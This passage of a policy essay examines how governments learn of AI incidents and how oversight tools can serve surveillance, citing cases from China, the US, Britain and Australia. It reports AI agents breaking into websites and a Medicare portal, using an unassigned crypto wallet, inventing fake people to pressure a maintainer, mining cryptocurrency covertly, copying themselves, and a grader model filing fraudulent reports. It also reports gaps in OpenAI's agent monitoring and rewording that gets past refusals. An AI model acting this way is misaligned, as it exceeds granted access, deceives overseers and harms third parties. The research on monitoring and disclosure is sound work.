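Suppose, as an invented example, that company staff notice 50 of 100 incidents and the companies report 30. Without any other source, the regulator learns of 30. If journalists and independent researchers expose a third of all incidents, whether or not companies have reported them, the regulator learns of about 53. A government that forced companies to report everything they noticed, but allowed no free press, would learn of 50. With both compulsory reporting and a free press, it would learn of about 67. Compulsory reporting can therefore make up for much of the information lost to censorship, provided companies obey. Neither compulsory reporting nor a free press helps with incidents that nobody notices.

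### What Western companies and institutes have disclosed

OpenAI publishes a list of cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. It started the list after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by mid-October the list had reached 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. In October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

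Publication is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to disclose. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a framework, announced in September, for more systematic disclosure of unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI had not disclosed that agents took over a German-language wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, and the public found out only because a group of researchers documented them and Reuters reported the story. OpenAI explained that the case resembled ones it had already shared.

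Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers later found more traces of the agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, on text-sharing sites where agents had swapped over 100 messages about a task, and on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded their visits. The researchers needed no permission from OpenAI or a government because the traces were on public websites. Researchers in China could look for traces in the same way, but a Chinese platform could delete their findings, or the police could question them about how they had obtained the data.

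In July and August 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman 2026) describes their access to internal code and documents and their interviews with about a dozen staff. They found several ways agents could in principle avoid monitoring. They also estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

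Only OpenAI received the full 61-page report. The public got a summary, and so, as far as anyone has said, did regulators. Commercial secrecy therefore limits what officials learn in the United States too, though the secrecy was partly sensible in this case, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help people exploit them.

Government testers also make mistakes, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publicly reported one of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed data leaving a test system. Agents attempting a hacking exercise had been acting against real people on the open internet since 25 July. One had submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within an hour and published its account on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* admits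 that staff had left internet access on without reconsidering the decision as models improved, that no one was monitoring the tests as they ran, and that faulty instructions had made some tasks look impossible.

In October AISI published a second investigation, into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model most involved, had acted as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. Anthropic released its own analysis on the same day.

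### What has become public in China

Chinese researchers have published serious failures too. At the end of 2025, *Let It Flow*, a technical paper by a team linked to Alibaba, described an agent called ROME that, without any instruction to do so, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team first learned of this from the cloud provider's firewall, not from its own training records. A firewall log can serve the same purpose as the electricity figures Wallace used, because the people who run the project have little power to alter it.

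A year earlier, researchers at Fudan University had reported that one of Alibaba's open-weight models copied itself in nine out of ten trials. In a 2025 article in Nature, DeepSeek acknowledged that users could get unsafe answers from its R1 model much more easily by using tricks to get round its safeguards. Neither finding helps people organise a protest, so the censorship studies suggest the state would allow both to be published.

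These disclosures came in research papers, whose authors decide what to include. The SemiAnalysis review found that leading Chinese companies have published safety results for few of their models. China's many open-weight models partly make up for this, because foreign institutes can download and test them without permission. These tests show how a model behaves, but not whether an accident happened inside the laboratory that built it.

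News of a failure can also reach Chinese regulators quickly from the public. In March 2025 three university students died in Anhui province when a Xiaomi electric car hit a barrier on an expressway, seconds after its driver-assistance system warned of an obstacle. Relatives posted about the crash, and the story spread widely. Within days Xiaomi published a timeline based on the car's data. Less than three weeks after the crash, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems can do and restricted how they test and update them remotely. Most democracies would take longer. But the crash happened on a public road, where the company couldn't have hidden it, and the blame fell on a private firm.

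Officials depend on reporting duties to learn of failures that nobody outside the company sees. The 2023 Interim Measures require AI providers to report illegal content they discover, set up channels for complaints, and publish how long they take to respond. Users may also complain directly to the authorities. Jidong Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested how officials treat requests from the public by sending requests to 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third answered, and replies were considerably more common when the writer threatened to organise other people or to tell higher authorities. Complaints can therefore work in China, partly because of the dangers that censorship is meant to suppress. They suit harms that users experience, such as voice-cloning fraud, but few users could know that a laboratory's AI agent had escaped.

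Cybersecurity incidents fall under a stricter duty. Since November 2025 the CAC has required network operators to report serious ones, usually within four hours of discovery and within one hour for critical infrastructure. The rules punish concealment and offer leniency to operators who took reasonable precautions and reported promptly, which should make operators less afraid to report. California gives AI developers 15 days, so if Chinese operators comply, the CAC may know about many incidents well before a Western regulator would. The state also learns about software flaws through a separate reporting duty.

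But the reports go to the government, not the public, so outsiders can't tell how many operators comply. The duty to report also appears to fall on the operator of the damaged network. If one company's agent broke into another's system without leaving obvious signs, the victim wouldn't know to report it, and the company that built the agent might not be required to. The government's AI emergency guidelines deal with AI incidents directly, but companies don't have to follow them.

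### Why counts of incidents mislead

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split mainly shows that Anthropic had described its incidents in enough detail for METR to use them. It doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Chinese agents never misbehave. OpenAI later listed 19 cases, but it had started looking through old records and publishing what it found, so the longer list doesn't mean that its agents had become worse.

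International databases have the same weakness. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor that classifies AI incidents from press articles. Its entries, such as *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), can cover only what journalists could report, so a country with a censored press will tend to look safer.

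Comparing how often models fail requires the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. AISI's July test provides both for two models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3 percent). These rates come from a single hacking exercise with some safeguards switched off, and the runs weren't fully independent because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. They are still a better basis for comparing the two models than a count of the failures each company has chosen to publish. A similar test of Chinese models would be more informative than any comparison of disclosures.

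### The Australian Medicare breach

Democracies can also learn of AI incidents very late. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Australian officials did not learn of the break-in until September.

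Documents released in the Australian parliament show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tips from the public | 83 |
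| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

Well over half of the delay came before OpenAI is known to have noticed the breach. OpenAI then took up to a month to tell Australia, or longer if it found the breach before 12 August. The Australian government took the last nine days to pass the news to its own senior officials. Censorship played no part in the delay. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, since METR found that some of OpenAI's agent activity escaped the company's monitors. A legal deadline could have shortened the second period, but California's 15-day rule would probably not have applied, because for loss of control it covers incidents that cause death or injury.

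A Chinese government agency in the same position might have been no better off, because its duty to report within hours would have started only when it discovered the breach, and it would have had no more warning than Services Australia did. A Chinese laboratory that found such a breach in its own records would have faced much the same choice as OpenAI, but would also have feared what regulators might do to it.

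Australia's advantage came afterwards, because officials could not keep their own part in the delay secret. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). But Senator Fatima Payman then asked for the government's correspondence, and a minister had to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. These showed that OpenAI's warning had gone unread for a day and a half, and that government staff had worried the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

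The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Laws planned for 2027 may make AI companies report security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). In November the government also announced plans for a dedicated regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until those laws pass, Australia will depend on companies to report breaches voluntarily, or on researchers to find what the companies have missed.

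## Using oversight tools for surveillance and repression

Regulators who oversee AI collect information about models and their users, and they rely on software that finds or blocks harmful content. These tools are dual-use because police and propaganda offices can use much of the same information and software for repression. How easily a government can do this depends on what has to change. Sometimes nothing does, and a censor may need only a new list of targets. In other cases, a different office has to get access to the data.

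| Tool | What it gives a police or propaganda office | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identities | The name behind an account | Nothing where the police run the checks; elsewhere, police access |
| Output logs | What a person asked an AI system, and when | Police access to the provider's records |
| Provenance data | The service that made a file, and the file's number | Police access to the provider's logs, which may link the number to a person |
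| Content classifiers | A way to find posts, pictures or crowds of a chosen kind | A new list of targets |
| Refusal training | Silence, or the official version, on chosen subjects | A new list of targets |
| Reporting duties | Early knowledge of weaknesses in software | A new reader of the reports |

### When the police get the data

China's police ministry runs the national identity service, so its officers need no new access to use it. An identity system can also acquire a second purpose, as happened in Russia. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, including Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro that officials presented as a way to modernise payments. Sfera draws on passport and local government databases. By 2022, according to reports the paper cites, the authorities had used it to identify and detain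 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

Output logs are useful to police for a similar reason. Chinese AI providers must cut off users who repeatedly type forbidden material, so they must record who typed what. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), that Baidu says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases through its content moderation business. Those cases concerned fraud and cybercrime, but police could get the same help in a political case. Tencent sells a moderation system that gives users risk scores, keeps an audit trail, and can check group messages and nicknames in workplace software.

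The hidden label in a Chinese AI-generated file identifies the provider and gives the file a number, but doesn't identify the person who made it. If the provider's logs connect that number to an account, the police can trace a satirical clip to a registered phone number and its owner. Nobody appears to have documented such a case.

Colour printers are the nearest precedent. Many print faint yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time, which were meant to help catch counterfeiters. In 2017 The Intercept published a leaked document from the US National Security Agency, and outside experts read the printer's details from the dots. But the FBI had traced the leaker, Reality Winner, by starting from the agency's own record of who had printed the document, which was more useful to investigators than the dots.

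### Software flaws and the Ministry of State Security

The best-documented case of an oversight rule giving information to an intelligence service is a Chinese rule on reporting software flaws. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not release code that shows how to exploit it. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had failed to report a severe flaw in Log4j, software that much of the internet relied on.

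The rule has a protective purpose. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, says that the ministry's database probably helps Chinese security firms detect attacks. But an unpatched flaw is also a way into every computer that runs the software.

Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go. The regulation requires the industry ministry to share them with the police ministry and the national computer emergency centre, which runs an older database and gives partner organisations access to it. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. Using regulations, charters and membership lists, Cary and Del Rosso established that a channel exists, but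 they did not observe a particular flaw passing through it to a hacking team.

Other signs suggest that the state uses the flaws it collects. The Ministry of State Security has its own database, and 151 security companies contribute to it. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that these companies must supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the database tended to publish the most dangerous flaws late, probably because state hackers were using them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China were exploiting more previously unknown flaws, and called the new rule a likely cause. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mention a request to the police ministry for flaws that contestants had found at a Chinese hacking competition.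 USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by a commission that advises the US Congress, states without qualification that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

Published warnings also fell after the rule took effect. The emergency centre's database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that manufacturers were not receiving the reports, since the database would have published each flaw once its manufacturer released a patch. At least one foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry said the ministry told it nothing about flaws that others had found in its products.

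The United States keeps some software flaws secret too. Officials weigh a flaw's intelligence value against public safety, and Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes this process as generally favouring disclosure. The National Security Agency still kept one Windows flaw secret for years, until someone stole it and others used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017. The main difference is that American companies don't have to report the flaws they find to the government.

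AI makes China's 48-hour rule for reporting software flaws more valuable to an intelligence service, because models can now find flaws in large numbers. If a Chinese laboratory tests a model's hacking ability and the model finds a flaw in software the laboratory makes or uses, the rule presumably applies, and the safety test could give the state a new way to attack. Laws that require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities create the same problem in any country where the agency that receives the reports also carries out cyberattacks or works closely with one that does.

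### Changing the list of targets

Adding a category can be enough to turn a classifier into a tool of repression. In 2023 a town in Shanghai's Pudong district ordered an AI platform, which Baidu ultimately supplied, to analyse its camera footage. Ryan and colleagues found that the procurement document asked for software to spot illegally parked vehicles and also to monitor crowds and raise an alarm, without specifying which crowds. The platform can pass alarms to Pudong's "City Brain", a system that was reportedly connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021.

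China's content rules have also created a market for classifiers. Because every platform must censor its users, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell moderation software to companies that could not build their own. Human reviewers still handle satire and coded language. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that reviewers most commonly earned 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Many of these jobs include correcting the software's mistakes, so low-paid censors help improve the software that may replace them. Some employers wanted reviewers who read Uyghur or Tibetan. The state is also funding language models for minority languages, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in them.

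Safety tests can also include political prohibitions. In 2024, Fudan University and a state standards institute released a set of test questions for China's content standard. The set covers real dangers such as terrorism, but it also classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

Ryan and colleagues tested whether censorship extends to pictures. They chose 160 images on 12 subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen protests and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and added three control groups. The researchers asked four Chinese and two American models to describe each image and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times. They tested two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM, on the developers' services in Singapore and also on American hosts.

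On Alibaba's service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive images. On the American host, it answered 98 percent of them in English, 80 percent in Simplified Chinese and 65 percent in Traditional Chinese. GLM gave blank replies to many images on Z.ai's service but answered nearly everything on the American host. GLM's refusals therefore seem to come mostly from a filter around the model, while some of Qwen's come from the model itself.

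Alibaba's filter also blocked harmless material. One control group consisted mainly of protests in other countries, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' protest. Qwen answered all of those prompts on the American host but only 85 percent on Alibaba's service. When models replied, some repeated the official line. Shown a 2009 Falun Gong protest in London, Baidu's Ernie mentioned the group's persecution when replying in English, but warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults" when replying in Simplified Chinese.

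The tests ran on servers outside China, so users in China may see stricter behaviour. ChatGPT sometimes withheld information too. It didn't name China's former president Hu Jintao in a photograph, which Ryan and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's privacy policy.

The same study also covers the courts, where AI can weaken the human oversight that AI rules elsewhere are meant to protect. Shanghai's "206 System", built by the company iFlyTek, helps prosecutors review evidence and recommends sentences. It has used more than 50 variables to assess suspects, including their occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors in the same service must explain their reasons and complete an approval form if they prefer probation when a newer model recommends prison. They tell defendants what the system recommended, but not how it works or how accurate it is. Ryan and colleagues took many such descriptions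 from officials and suppliers, who have reason to exaggerate, and did not check in detail how well the systems perform.

### Alignment methods as a censor's toolkit

Alignment research tries to make AI models act as people intend, which includes refusing to help with serious harm. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods are dual-use because they work for whatever values the person in charge chooses. They count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest it.

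They compare three stages at which a developer or a state can control what a model says:

| | Filtering the training data | Further training on desired answers | Controls while the model is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's parameters | The running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
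| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Ball and Hackemann describe cases in China and the United States. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models. The CAC, China's internet regulator, reportedly wants companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on ideology and criticism of the party. In the United States, Elon Musk's company changed Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reflect Musk's political views. Some of the changes led Grok to praise Hitler.

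These cases show that censors and owners use the methods, but not how much alignment research adds to what they could do without it. For crude control it probably adds little. Keyword lists and human reviewers came first, and a government can ban a model outright, an objection that Ball and Hackemann discuss. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States and found that a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of them express more authoritarian views. A model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian its answers were. Someone who wants a chatbot to produce propaganda therefore needs a few lines of text and no new research. The two models that resisted suggest that alignment might also protect against this misuse, if their training made them resist.

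Oversight research helps censors more where their censorship now fails. A more accurate classifier would let the Indian farmers' protest through and block only what the censor wanted blocked, so users would notice the censorship less. Liu and colleagues got past most of the Chinese models' English refusals by rewording requests. A method that made models refuse reworded requests for bomb recipes could also make them refuse reworded questions about banned history. Protection against retraining may create the sharpest conflict. Perplexity could remove political censorship from DeepSeek's R1 because the model's parameters were public. A technique that stopped criminals from removing the safeguards in open-weight models could have stopped Perplexity too.

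Secure test environments, tests for dangerous capabilities and monitors that watch a company's own agents carry much less of this risk, because they don't determine what the public can read. Monitoring customers' conversations is riskier because it creates logs that police may want. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help auditors find out what a model knows but withholds, but it could also help censors find information they still want to remove.

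Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because badly aligned models also hurt people. They propose that developers disclose their alignment policies and data at least to independent auditors, that researchers build tests for suppressed information in many countries, and that users can choose among several competing models. Competition will not help people whose government blocks foreign models. Tests are more promising, since researchers can often run them without the developer's cooperation. Researchers who invent a stronger refusal method could also measure whether it enforces a ban on political history as well as one on nerve-agent recipes. A method that worked only for narrow technical knowledge would be safer to publish.

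### Surveillance systems in democracies

Sania and colleagues expected democracies and autocracies to differ in the features that help authoritarian control. They followed their six systems through ten stages, from the first idea to current use, and found many of the same weaknesses under both kinds of government.

In the United States, Flock Safety supplies cameras that read car number plates. Its network covers more than 6,000 cities, and its customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations, own the footage. Police officers must give a reason for each search, but many enter reasons too vague for an audit to reveal misuse. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies get round state limits. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office was worried about her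 safety.

Israel's Lavender system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, with an error rate of about 10 percent. The army says analysts check each target against international law, but according to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the person was male. In Britain, outside auditors found that the police officers who run facial recognition vans had wide discretion over how to use them.

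The most extensive system was in Xinjiang, where it combines medical, biometric, location and utility records on Uyghurs. Its detention decisions came from simple rules, so repression on that scale didn't need advanced AI. According to Ryan and colleagues, the police had orders to follow the system without question, even though early versions misidentified people.

Of the six systems, officials formally shut down only Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which the city built to detect welfare fraud. Its developers found during testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch. The city worked with outside evaluators, disclosed the pilot results, and dropped the system after the pilot showed that it did worse than the existing process.

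These cases are good evidence that democracies build surveillance systems with dangerous weaknesses, but poor evidence that the type of government makes no difference. Sania and colleagues studied only six systems, chosen partly for the amount of public information about them. They looked for features that enable control and left those that restrain it to later research, though the Amsterdam case suggests that the restraints matter.

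### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use a security power against a company that tries to limit surveillance. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

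In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. The laws behind such designations are meant to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the label normally applies to companies from countries the US regards as adversaries, and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

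The government's case was about reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority that upheld the designation on 25 September, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised by the contract. The majority also accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). When the same court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk.

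This concern is reasonable. An army can't easily depend on a tool that may refuse an order, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide which lawful uses to allow. Ball and Hackemann's own definition of misuse covers companies that use alignment to serve their private interests.

Two other judges disagreed with the government. The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, and a California court had blocked one of them in March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In August the court's judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no grounds to believe the company would sabotage its model. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes her ruling as a finding of unconstitutional retaliation for speech. The government replied that the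 second designation was a separate action under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The appeals court then upheld the second designation by two votes to one, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

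None of this proves that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance. But other suppliers may conclude that insisting on such limits is expensive. Unlike Ant in 2020, Anthropic was able to challenge the government publicly and won one of its two cases.

### Which safeguards need independent institutions

Purpose limits, which restrict data to the use for which an agency collected it, do little unless a court or regulator can enforce them against the police and punish officials who break them. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement work. Flock's customers must state a purpose to run a search, but a vague entry is enough.

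Separate custody means that no single body holds all the data. One organisation might verify identities while another keeps the logs, with a judge's order required to combine them. In China this would offer little protection, because the party controls the police, prosecutors and courts and could direct every custodian. Flock's network shows that dividing data among thousands of private owners doesn't guarantee safety either. Cryptography, as in the anonymous credentials that Adler and colleagues proposed, provides a stronger separation that doesn't depend on an honest police force, although a government could refuse to adopt the system or replace it.

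Keeping records only briefly protects people against later governments as well as the present one, since nobody can hand over a deleted record. Sania and colleagues recommend explicit limits on how long data is kept, along with strict rules on sharing it between agencies. AI rules often set minimum retention periods instead. China requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, and the EU's AI Act sets the same minimum for logs from high-risk systems unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise.

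Investigators need old records. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing old runs, so a 30-day limit on keeping records might have destroyed the evidence. Regulators could require companies to keep records of their own agents for a long time but delete customers' conversations soon. This would preserve much of the safety benefit and give the police less to search. Someone would still have to check that companies delete the data.

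Courts can restrain the police only if judges are independent and can see how a system works. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. British police still use the technology. In China, courts acquitted just 418 criminal defendants in 2024, and defence lawyers in Shanghai can't examine the model behind a sentencing recommendation. Even independent judges may defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court did in Anthropic's case.

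Outside audits of police systems need access, permission to publish, and officials who will act on a bad result. Sania and colleagues recommend setting pass marks before a pilot begins, because clear criteria make it easier for officials to abandon a failing system. Audits of published models need none of these. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models from abroad, partly on American servers, without needing Beijing's consent. Censorship inside an open-weight model is therefore among the easier abuses for outsiders to detect. They have no comparable way to check who reads China's identity records and chatbot logs.

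## Whether oversight powers help rulers stay in power

When police misuse an identity database, a later government can dismiss them and compensate the people they harmed. But if the database helps the current government stay in office indefinitely, there may be no later government to do so. Entrenchment means making the people in power harder to remove, and oversight tools could cause it in several ways.

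Oversight powers could help rulers stay in power by making opponents cheaper to find. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people. Software that matches faces or reads messages does part of that work at much lower cost, and officials can act before a protest forms. In June 2022, officials in Henan province turned the COVID health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which kept them off trains and out of public buildings. Many of the customers had planned to travel to Zhengzhou to demand their frozen savings. The officials used an existing system and didn't have to arrest anyone. After a public outcry, the city punished five of the officials.

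Rulers also depend on people who may refuse orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the leadership had to find another commander. That October, security forces in Leipzig did not move against a crowd of about 70,000, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. If software does more of the watching and sorting, rulers depend on fewer people who could refuse.

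Powers granted in an emergency may outlast it. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave several surveillance powers an expiry date. Congress then kept renewing them. One of these powers, which the National Security Agency had used to collect most Americans' phone records, lapsed only in 2020. A severe AI accident could lead to a similar law, such as one giving officials lasting access to chatbot users' records. But emergency powers don't always last. China largely scrapped its health codes within months of ending its zero-COVID policy.

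### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps an authoritarian government keep control concerns police purchases of facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses a database that software compiles from news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. From about three million government contracts, it identifies 28,023 that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition firms. It also uses records of the software that 7,837 such firms registered with the industry ministry.

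They first looked at whether unrest leads police to buy more. Comparing each prefecture (an area between a province and a county) with itself over time, they found that a one standard deviation rise in unrest was followed by a 0.2 standard deviation rise in purchases the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies.

Something else, such as rapid growth, might cause both unrest and police purchases of facial recognition, so the researchers used the weather to check. Thunder or rain can affect whether people gather on a particular day, but gives the police no separate reason to buy the technology. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking into account whether unrest was under way elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way also led to purchases, and the estimated effect was nearly twice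 as large as the estimate made without weather data.

Finding out whether the technology works is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places that already had more or less of it. In simplified form, their equation is:

*Unrest* = *b*₁ × *AI* + *b*₂ × *Weather* + *b*₃ × (*Weather* × *AI*) + local and time effects

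Here *AI* is the stock of facial recognition that local security bodies had bought by the previous quarter, and each quantity is in standard deviations from its average. The estimates are 0.92 for *b*₂ and −0.23 for *b*₃. A one-standard-deviation increase in weather that favours protest therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock, but by only 0.69, about a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation higher. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce it. Nor did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks, which makes it unlikely that the result simply reflects better-run local governments.

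Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This somewhat supports the idea that rulers will need fewer people.

The purchases also helped the industry. In the two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm registered about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms were also about three times as likely to begin exporting, although very few did. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, since police spending improves the products that police then buy.

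The result on protest is less certain than the result on purchases. The estimate of *b*₃ is statistically significant at the 5 percent level or only at the 10 percent level, depending on which local conditions the researchers control for. Censorship could also affect the estimate if police with better technology are better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

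They also say that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI. The study measures protests over a few years, and a government can survive many protests or fall after very few. It also covers a technology that police bought for policing. Nobody has done a similar study of model filing, content labels or laboratory inspections. The findings are most relevant to identity control, which also helps police connect an act to a person.

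Other research is mixed. Xu Xu (2021) studied Chinese counties that adopted an earlier system of digital surveillance, and found that they then arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. But in *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance still depends mainly on the party's organisation and on informants, who may make up about 1 percent of the population. Protests also continue despite the technology. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Some of the rise may come from better detection, and most of these protests were about wages, housing and other economic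 grievances that didn't threaten the party.

### The argument for extreme surveillance

Some writers think the world may one day need much more surveillance than China has now. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

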